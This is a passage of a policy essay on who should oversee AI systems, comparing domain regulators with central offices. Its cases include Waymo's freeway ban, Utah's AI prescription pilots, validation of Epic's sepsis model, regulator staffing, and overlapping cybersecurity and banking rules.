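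The DMV also had evidence from earlier in the year. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counted at least 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into highway construction zones, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled the cars, telling the federal auto safety regulator that they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). It updated its software and returned to the freeways in late July (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

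The November incidents suggested that these fixes hadn't worked. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the cars had made "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment, despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

Waymo responded that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes largely isolated. It also claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. Both sides could be right, since a car can be safer than a person on average and still be dangerous to a road crew in a closed lane. The DMV's order allowed for this by letting Waymo's rides on city streets continue.

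To return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Most of the evidence will have to come from Waymo. The company also said in July that it had made improvements, so the department has good reason to test its claims more carefully this time.

### Utah's prescription pilot

A domain regulator can also relax its rules for an AI system. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Two offices in the state's Department of Commerce approved the pilot: the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, and the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws for doctors and many other occupations.

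The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is a central body that has to share its main power with a domain regulator. It can change how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited time, but according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field has to join the agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months from the day Nolla makes the AI available. The state calls the arrangement "regulatory mitigation" and says it doesn't endorse the product. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal and can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Patients and other state agencies can still take legal action over physical harm under any law the agreement doesn't waive. That provision doesn't include the Division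 of Professional Licensing, which normally regulates prescribing, so the division has apparently limited its own power during the pilot.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians' control loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the damage from a mistake.

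These numbers are large enough to catch common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the first 500 patients would include no such case about 60 percent of the time. Finding the problem would then depend on the weekly sample, which might take a long time.

Utah used a similar approach in an earlier pilot that let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Physicians checked the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10 percent of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on doctors' licensing, objected that the state hadn't consulted it and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

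Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Utah kept expanding the pilots and added three in October, including another for refills, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). So although a domain regulator signed the Doctronic agreement, the doctors who advise it had no say. Assigning oversight to a field's regulator doesn't guarantee that experts in that field will make the decisions.

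Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, criticized pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Utah argues that a closely monitored year will produce evidence about AI's effects before the state makes permanent policy. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators for its health pilots. The pilots are a reasonable way to learn about the technology if the evaluators publish what they find and the state is willing to end a pilot that goes badly.

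### Where these powers run out

As with the Texas claims-screening model, a domain regulator has no authority over software used outside its field, even if the same software is also used within it. Some uses of AI have no licensing agency. Most employers, for example, don't need a license to hire people, and New York City passed a separate law on hiring algorithms. Cross-sector enforcers, such as state attorneys general, cover some of the gaps.

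State borders also limit the DMV's authority. The DMV's order didn't apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo also offered freeway rides. Waymo paused those rides voluntarily and could resume them without the DMV's permission.

Rules that assume a human decision-maker can be hard to apply to AI. For example, police normally give a speeding ticket to the driver, but they can't do that if the car has no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer saw dangerous driving.

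Medical licensing poses a harder problem. The law on prescribing is based on a licensed person making the decision. A medical board can suspend that person for bad judgment, but an AI has no license to suspend. Utah's agreement makes Nolla responsible and keeps the company liable for harm, but a company doesn't have the training or professional duties that a license is meant to guarantee.

Medical device regulation was designed for products that stay the same after sale. By January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices through the routes it uses for other devices. A significant change to a device normally requires a new review, which is a poor fit for a model that the manufacturer may want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer can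 then make the planned changes without applying again, but any other significant change still requires a new review.

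## Who has the expertise to judge an AI system?

An overseer with the legal power to inspect an AI system also needs three kinds of knowledge to know what to look for. Technical knowledge covers how the system works, including what data it learned from and how someone could attack it. Field knowledge covers what counts as a good decision, such as which patients need treatment or which price differences are fair. Local knowledge covers how the system behaves with the records, staff and customers of the place that uses it.

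Central IT offices usually have the most technical knowledge, although staff who learned it by running networks and buying software may know little about machine learning. Domain regulators know more about the field where a system is used. Neither has much local knowledge, which is mostly held by the staff who use the system every day in places like hospital wards and benefits offices.

| Knowledge | Who tends to have it | What can go wrong without it |
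|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | AI developers, central IT offices, a few large regulators | The overseer trusts a good score from a flawed test, or misses a security hole |
| **Field** | Domain regulators and the professions they license | The system accurately predicts the wrong thing |
| **Local** | The organizations that use the system | A system that worked well in one place fails in another |

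All three kinds of knowledge have mattered in judging one widely used medical program, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose software holds the medical records of much of the US, released a model to predict it. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

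In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. They compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, even though it set off alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalizations. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert, had sepsis that clinicians hadn't treated with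 antibiotics in time.

Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, but billing practices vary and are a poor guide to who had it. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, although they often miss it.

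Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, given how Epic defined sepsis. A reviewer who knew only machine learning could have repeated Epic's calculations and approved the model. To find the problem, the reviewer would also have to know how hospitals bill and how doctors diagnose sepsis.

### A flaw in the data

Technical review found a different problem in the original model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and the model appears to have detected the illness. Data scientists call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

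A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested the model using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model did no better than a coin toss. A doctor on the ward might not have noticed the problem, because the high scores often belonged to patients who had sepsis. Finding the problem required checking when each piece of information had entered the record.

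Technical and domain knowledge often overlap. The 2021 team, which included doctors, nurses and an engineer, had already removed some scores produced after a clinician had stepped in.

A government tool can have the same kind of hidden flaw. Staff at the California rent assistance program could check thousands of the chatbot's answers, find them all correct, and still not discover that an applicant could trick it into revealing someone else's income, which a security tester would test for.

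Technical skill alone can also mislead a government. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the transcript of a UK parliamentary hearing, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, described how the tax authority tried to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 percent of cases, the people it identified hadn't permanently left. Some may have returned across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. A reviewer who checked only that the software read the travel data correctly could miss this error, but someone who knew the border might have expected it.

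### Why local tests matter

The sepsis model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests of the original version. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

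In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one in every system. All four had tuned the model first, so the study doesn't show how well it works without tuning.

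The alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases still varied widely. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A regulator that required 37 everywhere would make Michigan miss more cases, and one that required 14 would give Emory many more false alarms. Even with each hospital's own threshold, at least 74 percent of the alerts were false.

The hospitals' routines mattered too. The model needs a blood count to score patients reliably in their first hour. About 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases lacked one in that hour, compared with 10 percent of Emory's.

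Some of the disagreement is about medicine, and better testing can't settle it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. They counted 2,366 sepsis cases under one standard definition and 5,832 under another. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions, so a vendor could report higher accuracy by choosing a favorable one.

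The Massachusetts study was a silent trial, in which the model scored patients for almost six months without staff seeing the scores. Overseers could require a trial like this before launch without knowing each hospital well, but they would need staff who could tell a good trial from a bad one. Many hospitals skip local tests, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study.

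The FDA, a domain regulator, claims authority over some software that supports clinical decisions. Its January 2026 guidance on this software lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the products the agency treats as medical devices, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers. The guidance clarified some points but kept many of the agency's earlier policies, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). How well the FDA can judge these products depends partly on its staff.

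### How many specialists regulators have

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, examined whether UK regulators were ready for AI in *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. It interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields, and found significant gaps in skills, coordination and resources. Many regulators were at an early stage of preparing. Regulators also had trouble hiring and keeping specialists, though the study did not count how many each one had.

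At the February 2026 parliamentary hearing, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, said it had about 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Ofcom's chief executive had earlier told a House of Commons committee that 50 of its roughly 1,350 employees worked on data science and machine learning. The categories differ slightly, but the number of specialists seems to have grown only modestly.

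Ofcom is relatively well funded. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget, however, has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35 percent cut, even though the commission has taken on more work. *AI regulation in the UK*, a review by the law firm Bird & Bird, also found that some regulators had too little money and technical expertise to respond meaningfully to AI.

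US federal regulators have lost staff. The FDA's workforce shrank by about 21 percent, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads*. The agency's device center used to publish its headcount but omitted it from its 2025 report, so outsiders can't easily tell how many device reviewers remain. Layoffs in 2025 hit the teams that worked on AI and digital health, including researchers who helped evaluate imaging devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*.

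The FDA was short of staff even before the cuts. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, it lacked the resources to meet its three-month goal for closing device recalls, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The device center issued 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to MedTech Dive. Some of that drop may reflect the administration's wish for fewer rules. The 2025 documents included draft guidance on AI-enabled devices.

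In Transportation Today's *Congress members warn ‘gutting’ NHTSA puts Americans at risk*, Senator Maria Cantwell said the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal auto safety regulator, had lost a quarter of its employees. She said its automation office, which oversees driverless cars, had only four people at one point. Cantwell is a critic of the cuts, but the agency's own account suggests that it has a lot to learn. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was still "finalizing its introductory research" into the AI techniques that driving systems use. By then, companies were already carrying passengers in driverless cars.

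### Learning by regulating

Regulators don't have to hire all their expertise, because they can also develop it by regulating. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue this in *Beyond regulatory capture*, using the example of cybersecurity standards for the US electric grid, where regulators and industry built much of the expertise together. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies often hold the knowledge that regulators need, and many scholars worry that regulation will end up serving the companies. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that this worry has narrowed people's understanding of expertise.

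Protecting the grid takes knowledge of both electrical equipment and computer attacks. A utility engineer knows which control computers can't be restarted without risking the power supply, while a security specialist knows what an attacker could do to a computer that nobody has updated. When the two have to agree on a standard, and later on whether a utility has met it, each learns some of what the other knows.

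Insurance regulators may be doing something similar with their AI evaluation tool. Examiners learn which questions produce useful answers, and insurers discover what records they should have kept. The sepsis model also improved after outside researchers published criticisms, although much of that work came from hospitals and universities.

The grid example is a limited model for AI. Utilities rarely leave the business, so their regulators have years to learn from them, whereas an AI vendor may replace its product before an examiner understands it. A regulator also needs enough capable staff to question what companies tell it. Without them, it may adopt the industry's views, which is one route to regulatory capture.

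### Would a central pool of specialists solve the shortage?

The Alan Turing Institute proposed a shared hub that would train UK regulators' staff, build common tools and lend out expertise. An independent body would run it, and regulators would join voluntarily. A hub makes most sense for small regulators. An agency that reviews two AI systems a year can't justify hiring a full-time specialist but could borrow one for a few weeks. Technical problems also recur across fields, so someone who has found label leakage in a medical model could look for it in an insurance model.

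The UK already has a smaller arrangement, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which four regulators work together voluntarily. In June 2026 it published lessons from sessions on how its members use generative AI in their own work (DRCF, 2026). But at least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, so most are outside the forum.

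Pooling specialists doesn't create more of them. If Ofcom's 60 or so AI specialists were divided equally among 13 regulators, each would have fewer than five. Sharing works well if regulators need help at different times, but not if a new general-purpose model reaches every field in the same month. A single pool is also easier for a government to cut than specialists spread across regulators.

Technical specialists don't have all the knowledge needed to judge an AI system. A central team could have found the leakage in Epic's model, but it would have needed doctors to choose a definition of sepsis and each hospital's data to choose a threshold. A regulator that borrowed these specialists would also need someone on its own staff who could ask them the right questions and use their answers.

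AI might help regulators do more with their current staff. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has urged financial regulators to use their own AI agents to monitor firms, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*. That could speed up routine checks, but regulators would then need people who could judge the regulators' AI as well as the firms'.

UK regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that they would prefer a coordinating body to a single AI regulator. Breeze wanted any such body to delegate to Ofcom the matters Ofcom understood best. The regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, and the committee wasn't persuaded; its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), called for a new AI regulator. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same limited supply of specialists as a hub would,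 and might draw some away from existing agencies.

In a US state, the obvious place for a shared team is the central IT office, which already works with every executive agency. But most state AI officers are short of staff, so their states would have to hire specialists before lending them out.

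## Do separate regulators produce consistent rules?

Domain regulators know their fields, but if each writes its own AI rules, the rules may be inconsistent. Most AI rules are too new to show whether this will happen. Cybersecurity and banking have longer records, because governments gave several regulators power over them years ago, and auditors and economists have since checked the results.

Consistency here means that similar systems face similar rules, no firm has to repeat the same work for different agencies, and no field goes without rules. Regulators can meet one of these conditions and fail another. In the US, a bank may have to report the same hack to several federal agencies, while a town's water utility may not have to report a hack to any.

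### Electricity, pipelines and water

The US has no single cybersecurity regulator for private industry. A company's obligations depend on which agency regulates its field, what powers Congress gave that agency, and often whether there has been a disaster.

Electricity has the oldest mandatory standards of the three. In 2005, two years after a blackout across the Northeast, Congress made reliability standards binding on the companies that run the high-voltage grid. The nonprofit North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The commission approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards in 2008. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) lists 12 of these standards, covering areas such as staff training, recovery plans and supplier security. Fines can exceed $1 million a day. The standards mostly don't apply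 to the local lines that bring power to homes, which the states regulate.

Pipelines had only voluntary security guidelines for almost 20 years. Their security regulator is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for screening airline passengers. In a ransomware attack in May 2021, criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's computers and demanded payment, which led the company to shut down a line that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Three weeks later, the TSA ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, and in July it ordered them to take specific technical precautions. Operators complained that many of these precautions suited office computers better than pipeline equipment. A year later, the TSA rewrote the order to set goals and let operators choose how to meet them.

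The drinking water regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also tried to impose a cybersecurity requirement, and failed. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, the inspections of public water systems that federal law already requires. The EPA called this an interpretation of its existing rules, so it didn't ask for public comment first. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the agency had created a new duty without following the proper procedure. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

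A 2018 law still requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. But the law sets no minimum level of protection and exempts smaller systems.

GAO's list of 117 federal cybersecurity regulations includes 22 for transport, 19 for energy and 19 for financial services, but has no row for water. This is partly because GAO counted only rules for private entities, and local governments run many water systems. GAO also warned that its search may have missed some rules. Still, a water utility has far fewer federal cybersecurity duties than a power company, and often fewer people to carry them out. Some small water facilities have only four or five employees, who may know nothing about cybersecurity, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats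 rise, report finds* (2026). Only 31 percent of the state CIOs surveyed for that article's source had money in their budgets to protect the infrastructure of local governments and special districts, compared with 65 percent for executive agencies.

These differences are hard to attribute to risk, since people need safe water at least as much as they need gasoline. The EPA lost because its statute was poorly suited to what it wanted to do, and the TSA moved quickly only after a crisis. A central cybersecurity regulator would also have needed a statute, but Congress could have covered all three fields with one law instead of waiting for an emergency in each.

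### One hack, several reports

Financial firms must follow rules from several agencies, and those rules don't always match. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found 45 federal rules in force at 22 agencies that require organizations to report cyber incidents, with seven more on the way, according to IT Brew's *cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the council behind the report, said that "everybody is desperate for some harmonization", meaning rules that match across agencies.

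In 2026, GAO used a different method, counting regulations that require the same type of report. Of the 117 regulations it examined, which come from 37 agencies, 48 require private companies to report incidents, and 80 require some kind of report if security plans and audits are included. Cybersecurity Dive described these 80, roughly 70 percent of the total, as redundant, but GAO called them only "potentially duplicative". Two rules that require the same type of report create extra work only if the same company is subject to both, so there is no duplication when a nuclear plant and a phone company each send a security plan to their own regulator.

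Overlap is easier to show in finance, where 15 of the 19 regulations on GAO's list require incident reports, and those 15 come from eight agencies. In July 2026, GAO held a panel with six industry representatives. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, a few of the financial participants described having to report one incident on three schedules.

| Who receives the report | Deadline | What the report is for |
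|---|---|---|
| **National Credit Union Administration** | 72 hours | Keeping credit unions safe and sound |
| **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, under a proposed rule | 72 hours for a serious incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Spotting attacks that affect many organizations and warning other targets |
| **Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)** | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Informing investors |

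Some of these differences make sense, because CISA needs a quick report even if some details are wrong, while investors need accurate information. But each agency also defines a reportable incident differently, so a company has to apply three definitions while it is still trying to get the attackers out. Participants in GAO's earlier panels said that reporting left them less time to respond to incidents. Companies have an interest in saying so, but it is probably true.

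Government offices have made the same complaint. GAO compared the security requirements that four federal agencies set for states that receive their data. It told Congress in 2024 that, depending on the agency, 49 to 79 percent of the requirements had details that conflicted with another agency's. For example, the agencies allowed different numbers of failed logins before a system had to lock the user out. Just over half of the state officials surveyed said that handling the conflicts took a great deal more staff time.

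More rules don't always produce more information. One electricity standard requires grid companies to report attacks, but they filed only 16 reports in its first four years, and none described an incident serious enough to meet the standard's main definition. The Department of Energy has its own incident form with a different threshold. NERC lets companies use that form for both purposes, which is a small example of agencies coordinating without merging.

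### Slow progress toward matching rules

Congress tried to fix incident reporting with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which required CISA, part of DHS, to write one reporting rule for all critical infrastructure. The law also created the council that produced the 2023 count, according to the law firm alert *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). The resulting DHS report made eight recommendations, including common definitions and deadlines. By May 2026, DHS hadn't reported any progress on them.

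CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. A lapse in the agency's funding then delayed public meetings, and the target slipped from May to September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, more than four and a half years after the law passed. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

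CISA's proposed rule on reporting hacks would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, many of which have never had a federal duty to report one. But for a bank, it could add one more report. CISA has proposed an exception for companies that already send another agency substantially similar information, so that a single report could satisfy both. How much the exception helps will depend on how many agencies sign up to it.

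The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, is responsible for making the regulators' rules consistent, but GAO found little progress. Officials paused the harmonization work ordered in a 2024 presidential memorandum while a new administration reviewed it, and the review was still going on in June 2026. A voluntary forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024. The cyber director's office didn't answer questions GAO sent in September 2025 and again in June 2026.

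In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Less than two months later he was leaving the government, having lost favor in disputes with other officials over AI security, Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*.

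The director's office was a weak test of central oversight because its role is to coordinate. Each regulator still writes its own rules under its own statute and doesn't have to change them when the office asks. A state that asked its chief AI officer to align the insurance department, the medical board and the motor vehicle agency would also be relying on persuasion.

Pearl (2026) argues in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that automated compliance makes it less important than ever to fix overlapping cyber rules. This is plausible for paperwork, since an AI model that has the facts of an incident could draft three reports almost as easily as one. Automation wouldn't help where two rules conflict or where a field has no rules.

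### One law, a dozen enforcers

The UK avoided some of the inconsistency of American rules by writing one set of rules and dividing up enforcement. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations, in force since May 2018, require operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report serious disruptions. Some online services have similar duties. Twelve authorities enforce the regulations, mostly the regulators or government departments already responsible for each field. The National Cyber Security Centre advises all of them but can't fine anyone. It publishes a common assessment framework, which most authorities use, though each can decide what counts as good enough.

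This arrangement leaves fewer fields out than the American one. Water and electricity companies have the same basic duties and face the same maximum fine of £17 million, but they may be treated differently depending on the regulator.

The government's 2022 review found that the regulations had improved security, but slowly. Just over half of the operators had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since 2018. The authorities' practices varied, and some had much more money and technical skill than others. The regulations also missed many serious attacks, because operators had to report an incident only if it disrupted the service. Intruders who spent months inside a power company's network without switching anything off could go unreported.

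In November 2025 the British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced, the bill would keep the separate authorities but give ministers more control over them, including the power to set strategic priorities for all of them to follow. Operators would have to give initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, including for some incidents that could have caused disruption but didn't. The bill would also cover large data centers and companies that manage other firms' IT. Britain has so far relied on existing regulators for AI as well, but without a shared law like this one.

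### Two examiners, one bank

The British record can't show how much of the unevenness comes from the regulators. If the water authority finds more failings than the energy authority, the water authority may be stricter, or water companies may have worse security. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where different regulators judged the same firm by the same rules.

Banking provided a test of whether separate regulators are consistent. In the US, a bank with a state charter has both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For many of these banks, federal and state examiners alternate full examinations, usually 12 or 18 months apart. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for those closest to failure. The scale covers capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash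 and exposure to market changes.

Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare the ratings each bank received from the two kinds of examiner. The schedule, not the bank's condition, decided who came next. A bank's finances change between examinations, but there is no reason for them to get worse every time it is the federal examiners' turn.

Federal examiners were systematically tougher than state examiners. They downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Under federal supervision, banks also reported worse loans and lower profits, and held more capital to absorb losses. This suggests that the differences between examiners affected how banks behaved as well as how they were rated.

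Tougher regulation isn't always better, since a regulator that is too harsh can stop sound banks from lending. But the study also found that where state regulators were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the rotation because it compares places that may differ in other ways. The researchers traced the gap between regulators mainly to how much weight each gave the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of working for them later.

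The study makes it doubtful that a common rule would be enough to keep AI oversight consistent. Two sets of trained examiners rated the same bank on the same scale and still gave different ratings. "High-risk" and "unfair" are vaguer than most banking terms, so AI examiners may well disagree more.

The bank study compares two levels of government in one field, so it doesn't show that a medical board and an insurance department would disagree about the same software, or by how much. It also doesn't show that a single regulator would be consistent, because examiners in different regional offices of one agency can differ too. Measuring disagreement between domain regulators would require a system that two of them both examine, such as a claims-screening model that one vendor sells to many customers. If the regulators shared their findings with each other, they could run a small version of the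 bank study themselves.

Disagreement between separate examiners may also have some value. A state examiner who knows that federal examiners will see the same loans next year has a reason to be careful. If only the federal government had examined these banks, it would have had no second opinion to compare with its own.

### When different rules are better

Rules sometimes differ between fields for good reasons. Locking users out after three failed logins makes sense for a bank's website, but in a power plant's control room it could shut out an operator during an emergency. The TSA ran into a similar problem with its pipeline order and had to rewrite it. A single alert threshold for an AI sepsis model would have suited one hospital and caused too many false alarms at another.

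A central body can get around this by writing broad rules, such as a duty to take "appropriate" measures. But somebody then has to decide what is appropriate for a hospital or a power plant, so the variation returns in enforcement, as it did in Britain.

Central bodies can also be slow to create and hard to change. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of international organizations to examine whether one global body should govern AI. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that a fast-moving technology could outpace negotiations like these.

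This part of their argument applies less well to a state or a country, where a legislature can create an agency by majority vote, without persuading 125 governments. Yet domestic rules that cover every field can also be slow. The TSA needed three weeks to issue its first pipeline order, while CISA has spent more than four years on a rule that has to suit banks, hospitals and dams. The comparison makes the TSA look a little faster than it was, since it had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines for almost two decades before that order.

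The argument about what happens once a central body exists carries over better. Cihon and colleagues call such bodies brittle, meaning that the features that make them stable and powerful also make it hard for them to adapt. If a single AI agency adopted a bad definition of a high-risk system, the mistake would apply in every field at once. Several regulators would all have to make the same mistake to do as much damage. The agency's existence could also discourage anyone from setting up something better. Centralization may also make capture easier by giving lobbyists a single target, though a powerful company can afford to lobby every regulator.

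Cihon and colleagues don't conclude that separate bodies are better. They think brittleness depends mostly on design, and that expiry dates or regular renegotiation can reduce it. They also give an example of how rules can conflict when nobody is in charge. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators were trying to reduce these gases, but countries took almost 30 years to agree on an amendment to phase them down.

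## Do agencies carry out what a central office orders?

A central office can avoid some of these inconsistencies by writing one rule for every agency. The agencies still have to follow the rule, usually with their own staff and money, and the central office has to check whether they did. Cybersecurity again offers a longer record than AI, because the US government has been issuing security orders to its own agencies for more than 20 years.

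### The federal information security law

Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act in 2002 and updated it with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act in 2014. Both go by the name FISMA, and both make each agency responsible for its own systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security standards. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy and oversees compliance.

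An agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to the damage a breach could do. It then chooses safeguards for that rating from a NIST catalog and tests them. A senior official authorizes the system to operate and accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. Each year the agency reports to OMB and Congress, and its inspector general, who works independently of the agency's managers, usually evaluates the security program.

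California's AI risk form also relies on agencies to rate themselves. FISMA requires a yearly independent evaluation as well, which should catch an agency that rates itself too favorably or skips the work.

The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, had reported serious problems with the agency's security program since 2007. In November 2014 the inspector general found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems had no valid authorization and recommended that the director consider shutting them down, but OPM kept them running. None of the 47 systems required employees to log in with a government smart card, although the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had told agencies in 2011 to start using the cards for this.

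Hackers were already inside OPM's network by then, using a login stolen from a contractor. OPM discovered them in April 2015. They had taken background investigation records, which can include details of debts and drug use, on 21.5 million people. They had also taken personnel records on 4.2 million people, many of whom were also in the first group. A House committee concluded in 2016 that security measures the government already required could have delayed or limited the theft, and might have prevented it.

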